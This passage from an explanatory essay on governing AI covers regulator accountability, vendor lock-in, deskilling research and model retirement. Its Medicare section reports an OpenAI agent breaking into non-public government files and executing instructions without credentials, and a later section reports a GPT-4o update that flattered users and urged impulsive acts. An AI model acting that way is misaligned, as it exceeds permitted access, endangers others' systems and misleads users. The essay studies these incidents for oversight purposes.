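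In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer platform in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks cases like this about computer systems partly show what would count as reasonable steps for AI, although regulators decided most of them before firms used AI widely.

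The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI. Its October 2026 guidance gives illustrative examples, including 20 short case studies, and creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). Firms are responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage. They need not be technical experts but must understand enough to challenge what they are told. Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the authority to intervene.

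The FCA also found firms that had installed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that when risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the failures are.

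The regime gives a senior manager a strong reason to demand an off switch, because she may need to prove that she took reasonable steps. But it doesn't guarantee that she gets one, since a firm can still give her the title and leave the controls with a supplier.

### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. Services Australia runs the portal, which holds statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

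| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and security officials hear of it | 9 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to a parliamentary inquiry | 17 |

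OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. The delay still mattered, because the agent had made the server carry out instructions without using an account or password. For twelve weeks Services Australia did not know that its portal had this weakness, and an attacker could have found it too.

The longest gap came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. If someone had been responsible for watching the runs as they happened, and had the tools to do it, the gap might have been up to 54 days shorter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors training models in real time during tests, and that it told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. This is only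 one case, and the account comes from Kwon, but it suggests that assigning this duty is practical. Searching afterwards is expensive, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records.

Under a duty to tell the affected party within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to send the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts. He told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Early notices will sometimes be wrong, but they let the recipient check its own server while the sender investigates.

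Services Australia also had duties. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for public tip-offs, and the security team saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear until about four days later. A named person with a duty to escalate could have prevented that delay. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, so the agency seems to have been unable to detect an intrusion into its own portal.

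The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. If the deadline runs only from when a company becomes aware of a breach, such a law would have cut 26 of the roughly 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard. It might also discourage companies from looking for breaches. A reporting law would therefore work better with a duty to monitor.

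### Does personal liability make people hide mistakes?

A caseworker who expects punishment for a wrong refusal has a reason to keep quiet about it, which makes the office less likely to notice the fault. Aviation has long experience with this problem. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

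The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports the next year and removed the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes and made it an offence not to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most earlier incidents had probably gone unreported, since a sixtyfold increase in mistakes is unlikely. But the law introduced protection and mandatory reporting together, so the rise can't show how many reports fear alone had suppressed.

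Besides fear, people stay silent because they don't realise that a problem is something to report. In 2012, inspectors from the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients. Staff had not thought of most of the others as something to report. Similarly, a caseworker who believes the agent "just works that way" won't report its mistakes, even if she feels safe doing so.

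This evidence mostly concerns frontline staff, such as pilots, controllers and nurses. It is a good argument against fining caseworkers, who have little power over the system, but a weaker one against fining a senior manager who could have bought better monitoring and chose not to. Her duty is to take reasonable steps, including reporting faults promptly.

The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But the FCA can also punish the senior managers of the firms that report, so it may run into the same difficulty that led the American regulator to involve NASA. If it wants to hear about near-misses, it will probably have to promise some leniency to people who report early.

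The benefits office can make that promise in its own rules. A caseworker who reports her own mistake within a week would face no discipline, and the city would pay the claimant's losses. A manager who learned of the arrears mistake in April and said nothing until June would be accountable for the delay, even if she had no part in the mistake.

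## Keeping a way out of a whole system

Once the claims manager knows about the arrears mistake, she may decide that the office should replace the agent altogether. That is a much bigger job than withdrawing a permission or correcting a refusal. After three years, the agent works with a scanning service, a letter system, a payment system and the forms of three other departments. The office approved each connection separately and could easily have reversed each one at the time.

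### How small steps add up

Suppose a system has n components. Replacing each one costs a, and rebuilding the connection between any two costs b. Since n components form n(n−1)/2 pairs, replacing the whole system costs

n·a + b·n(n−1)/2

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, five components cost 7 to replace and twenty cost 58. The larger system has four times as many components but costs over eight times as much to leave, and connections account for 38 of the 58. In most real systems some components are not connected to each other, so the cost grows more slowly than this, but it still grows faster than the number of components if each new one connects to a growing share of the old ones.

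A stable interface, which is a fixed, documented format for exchanging information between components, lowers b. If the payment service accepts requests in the same format from any agent, the office can change the agent without changing the payment service.

| Components | Cost per connection (b) | Replace all at once | Replace one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 58 | 96 |
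| 20 | 0.02 | 23.8 | 27.6 |

Replacing components one at a time takes more work because the office has to rebuild every connection twice, once when it replaces the component at each end. But if everything changes in one weekend, nobody can tell which change caused a fault. With stable interfaces, the extra work is small.

Interfaces cost money too. If fitting a component to the shared format costs 0.5, the office spends 10 on twenty components and saves 34.2 when it leaves. With five components, it spends 2.5 to save 1.8. In this example, the interface pays for itself with seven or more components, provided the office eventually leaves.

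An interface standardizes only the format of messages. Two models can receive the same payslip in that format and produce different decisions, as Han's tests showed.

### Formats, prompts, contracts and habits

The supplier may store claims, logs and provenance links in a format that only its own software can read. The office can negotiate a right to export them, but it should also test the export. Once a year, staff could load 200 exported claims into another program and try to use each one to answer a complaint. At half an hour per claim, this would take 100 hours. The test would show whether the export had preserved the link between a payslip and a payment.

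Prompts tie the office to a particular model. Staff may spend months rewording instructions until one model handles payslips well. Their test cases tend to be ones that this model once got wrong, so the tests may miss cases where another model would fail. The office could keep a second supplier ready by parallel running, in which the second model also assesses a random 5 per cent of claims (2,500 a year) but its answers have no effect. If the models disagreed on 4 per cent of those claims, a caseworker would need about 50 hours to examine the differences. The office would also have to pay the second supplier and share claimants' data with another company.

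A long contract can make leaving expensive even when the technology is easy to replace. A break clause is the remedy, though the supplier will probably charge for it. Under the office's rule for exits, a clause that costs €10,000 a year and would save €100,000 is worth buying only if the chance of using it is more than 10 per cent each year.

The public also gets used to a system. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had become attached to its manner. Claimants' attachment to a benefits agent will probably be more practical. They will learn where to upload a payslip, and advice charities will write guides to it.

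Introducing the system in stages limits these habits while the office is still learning. The office could start in one of its twelve districts and keep the telephone line and paper forms everywhere. But it would pay for two ways of working, and claimants in the other districts would wait longer for any improvement. Rare faults would also be harder to see, because a mistake that affected forty renewals across the city would affect only three or four in an average district.

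### Rules on switching

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers. This right would normally cover an agent that runs on its supplier's servers. A contract may require no more than two months' notice. The supplier then generally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must then have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching, but they may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

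The right covers the customer's own data, including data generated by its use of the service, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The benefits office could take its claims and probably its logs, but not the supplier's model. The Act exempts services built mostly for one customer from some of these duties, including the ban on switching charges. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for customised services under older contracts.

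The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Contracts should provide for knowledge transfer, moving data and models to another supplier, and clear pricing. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or bind cities. It sets no deadlines like those in the EU Data Act, so an agency's protection depends on the contract terms it negotiates.

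Both sets of rules mainly help customers leave a supplier. Neither obliges a supplier to keep running a model that a customer still wants to use.

### Do people lose the skill?

An office can own all its data and still be unable to leave a system because nobody remembers how to assess a claim. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date.

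The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days with the software, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which is better than 22.4 but no better than before the clinics had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors working without it had already grown used to its help.

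The clinics did not randomise patients between the earlier and later periods, so something else may have changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so hurried or tired doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

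A later trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

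| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results after the software was removed were almost the same as before it was introduced. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but caution that doctors may have improved over that time anyway.

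The results of the two trials can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to an office facing a sudden outage, and the Norwegian result to one giving up the software permanently. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish drop as a signal that needs further testing, but does not consider the Norwegian trial. Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating.

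These doctors all kept performing colonoscopies by hand. Caseworkers whose agent decides whole claims may stop assessing income, and those who know how may leave. The office therefore has more reason to worry about losing skills than either study suggests.

### Rehearsing the manual work

In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can reasonably hand some tasks to software and concentrate on others, but that this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend scheduling work with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

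The benefits office could ask each of eight caseworkers to decide ten claims a month without seeing the agent's answer. This would take 40 hours a month, and comparing the answers would also give the office an independent check on the agent.

The office should rehearse a whole day without the agent once a year. About 200 claims arrive on a working day and need 100 hours of manual work, but eight people working seven hours each have only 56. The office would learn that it can handle just over half the claims, so it needs to decide beforehand which ones can wait. Existing rent payments should continue automatically, and urgent new claims should come before refusals.

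### Taking a model back

OpenAI showed in April 2025 that a supplier can quickly reverse a change to a whole system. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

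The fault may have come from several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model too agreeable, according to OpenAI's early assessment. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements and users' reactions were good.

The reversal worked because OpenAI still had the old version, controlled every running copy of the new one, and acted before anyone had built much on it. OpenAI could not take back the advice people had received that weekend, and customers could not have restored the old version themselves.

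Suppliers also withdraw models that customers would rather keep. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day, and OpenAI had given newer models more of the warmth people had missed. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so software built on it did not immediately break.

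Other retirements did affect such software. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an email from OpenAI, lists a model for operating computers among those due to shut down on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June that it would close Agent Builder, a tool for making AI agents, on 30 November, giving customers 180 days' notice. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models and advises customers to test replacements well before retirement.

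Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement may be enough time to run old claims through a new model and correct the prompts. It is probably too short for a city that has to hold a public tender, so the city needs a second supplier under contract before the notice arrives. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, repeats a promise to preserve its models' weights. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic reverse the retirement, but it doesn't by itself let a customer keep using the model.

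When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete its copy and change the licence for later versions, but it can't delete everyone else's copies. Weights shared only with a limited group can also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA models for approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's requests to remove them.

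This permanence is useful to the benefits office because no supplier can retire a model that the office holds itself. But the office would have to pay for hardware and for people who can maintain it, and install its own corrections. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after publication, it can warn people but can't withdraw the model. It can postpone this loss of control by first offering the model only on its own servers, but this delays researchers and customers who need their own copy.

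### The case for commitment

An exit also affects how much people are willing to invest in the system. Suppose a supplier would spend €120,000 adapting its agent to the city's income rules and then earn €5,000 a month. If the office has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each month, the supplier can expect 20 months of income, or €100,000, and will refuse the work or raise its price. If the chance is 3 per cent, it can expect about €167,000 and will invest.

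The office could make the work worthwhile for the supplier by promising to stay for two years, with a right to leave early if it repays the part of the €120,000 that the supplier has not yet recovered. After a year, leaving would cost €60,000. The office should not have to pay if it leaves because the agent doesn't work.

A caseworker has little reason to spend weeks learning how an AI agent fails if she expects a different one next spring. Managers who can easily drop a system may also abandon one that needed only a few months of adjustment. After a successful trial in one district, a public promise to keep the system for two years could make the training worthwhile. The promise should still allow the office to stop using the system if it causes serious harm.

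Shared standards need the longest commitment. The office can replace its agent easily only if every department keeps using the same format for income and payments, so it has to make the format hard to change. A poor format would then last longer than any supplier. If it had a single field for monthly income and nowhere to record arrears, each new agent could repeat the March mistake. Before committing to a format, the departments should test it on claims with irregular pay and leave room to add fields later without breaking the existing ones.
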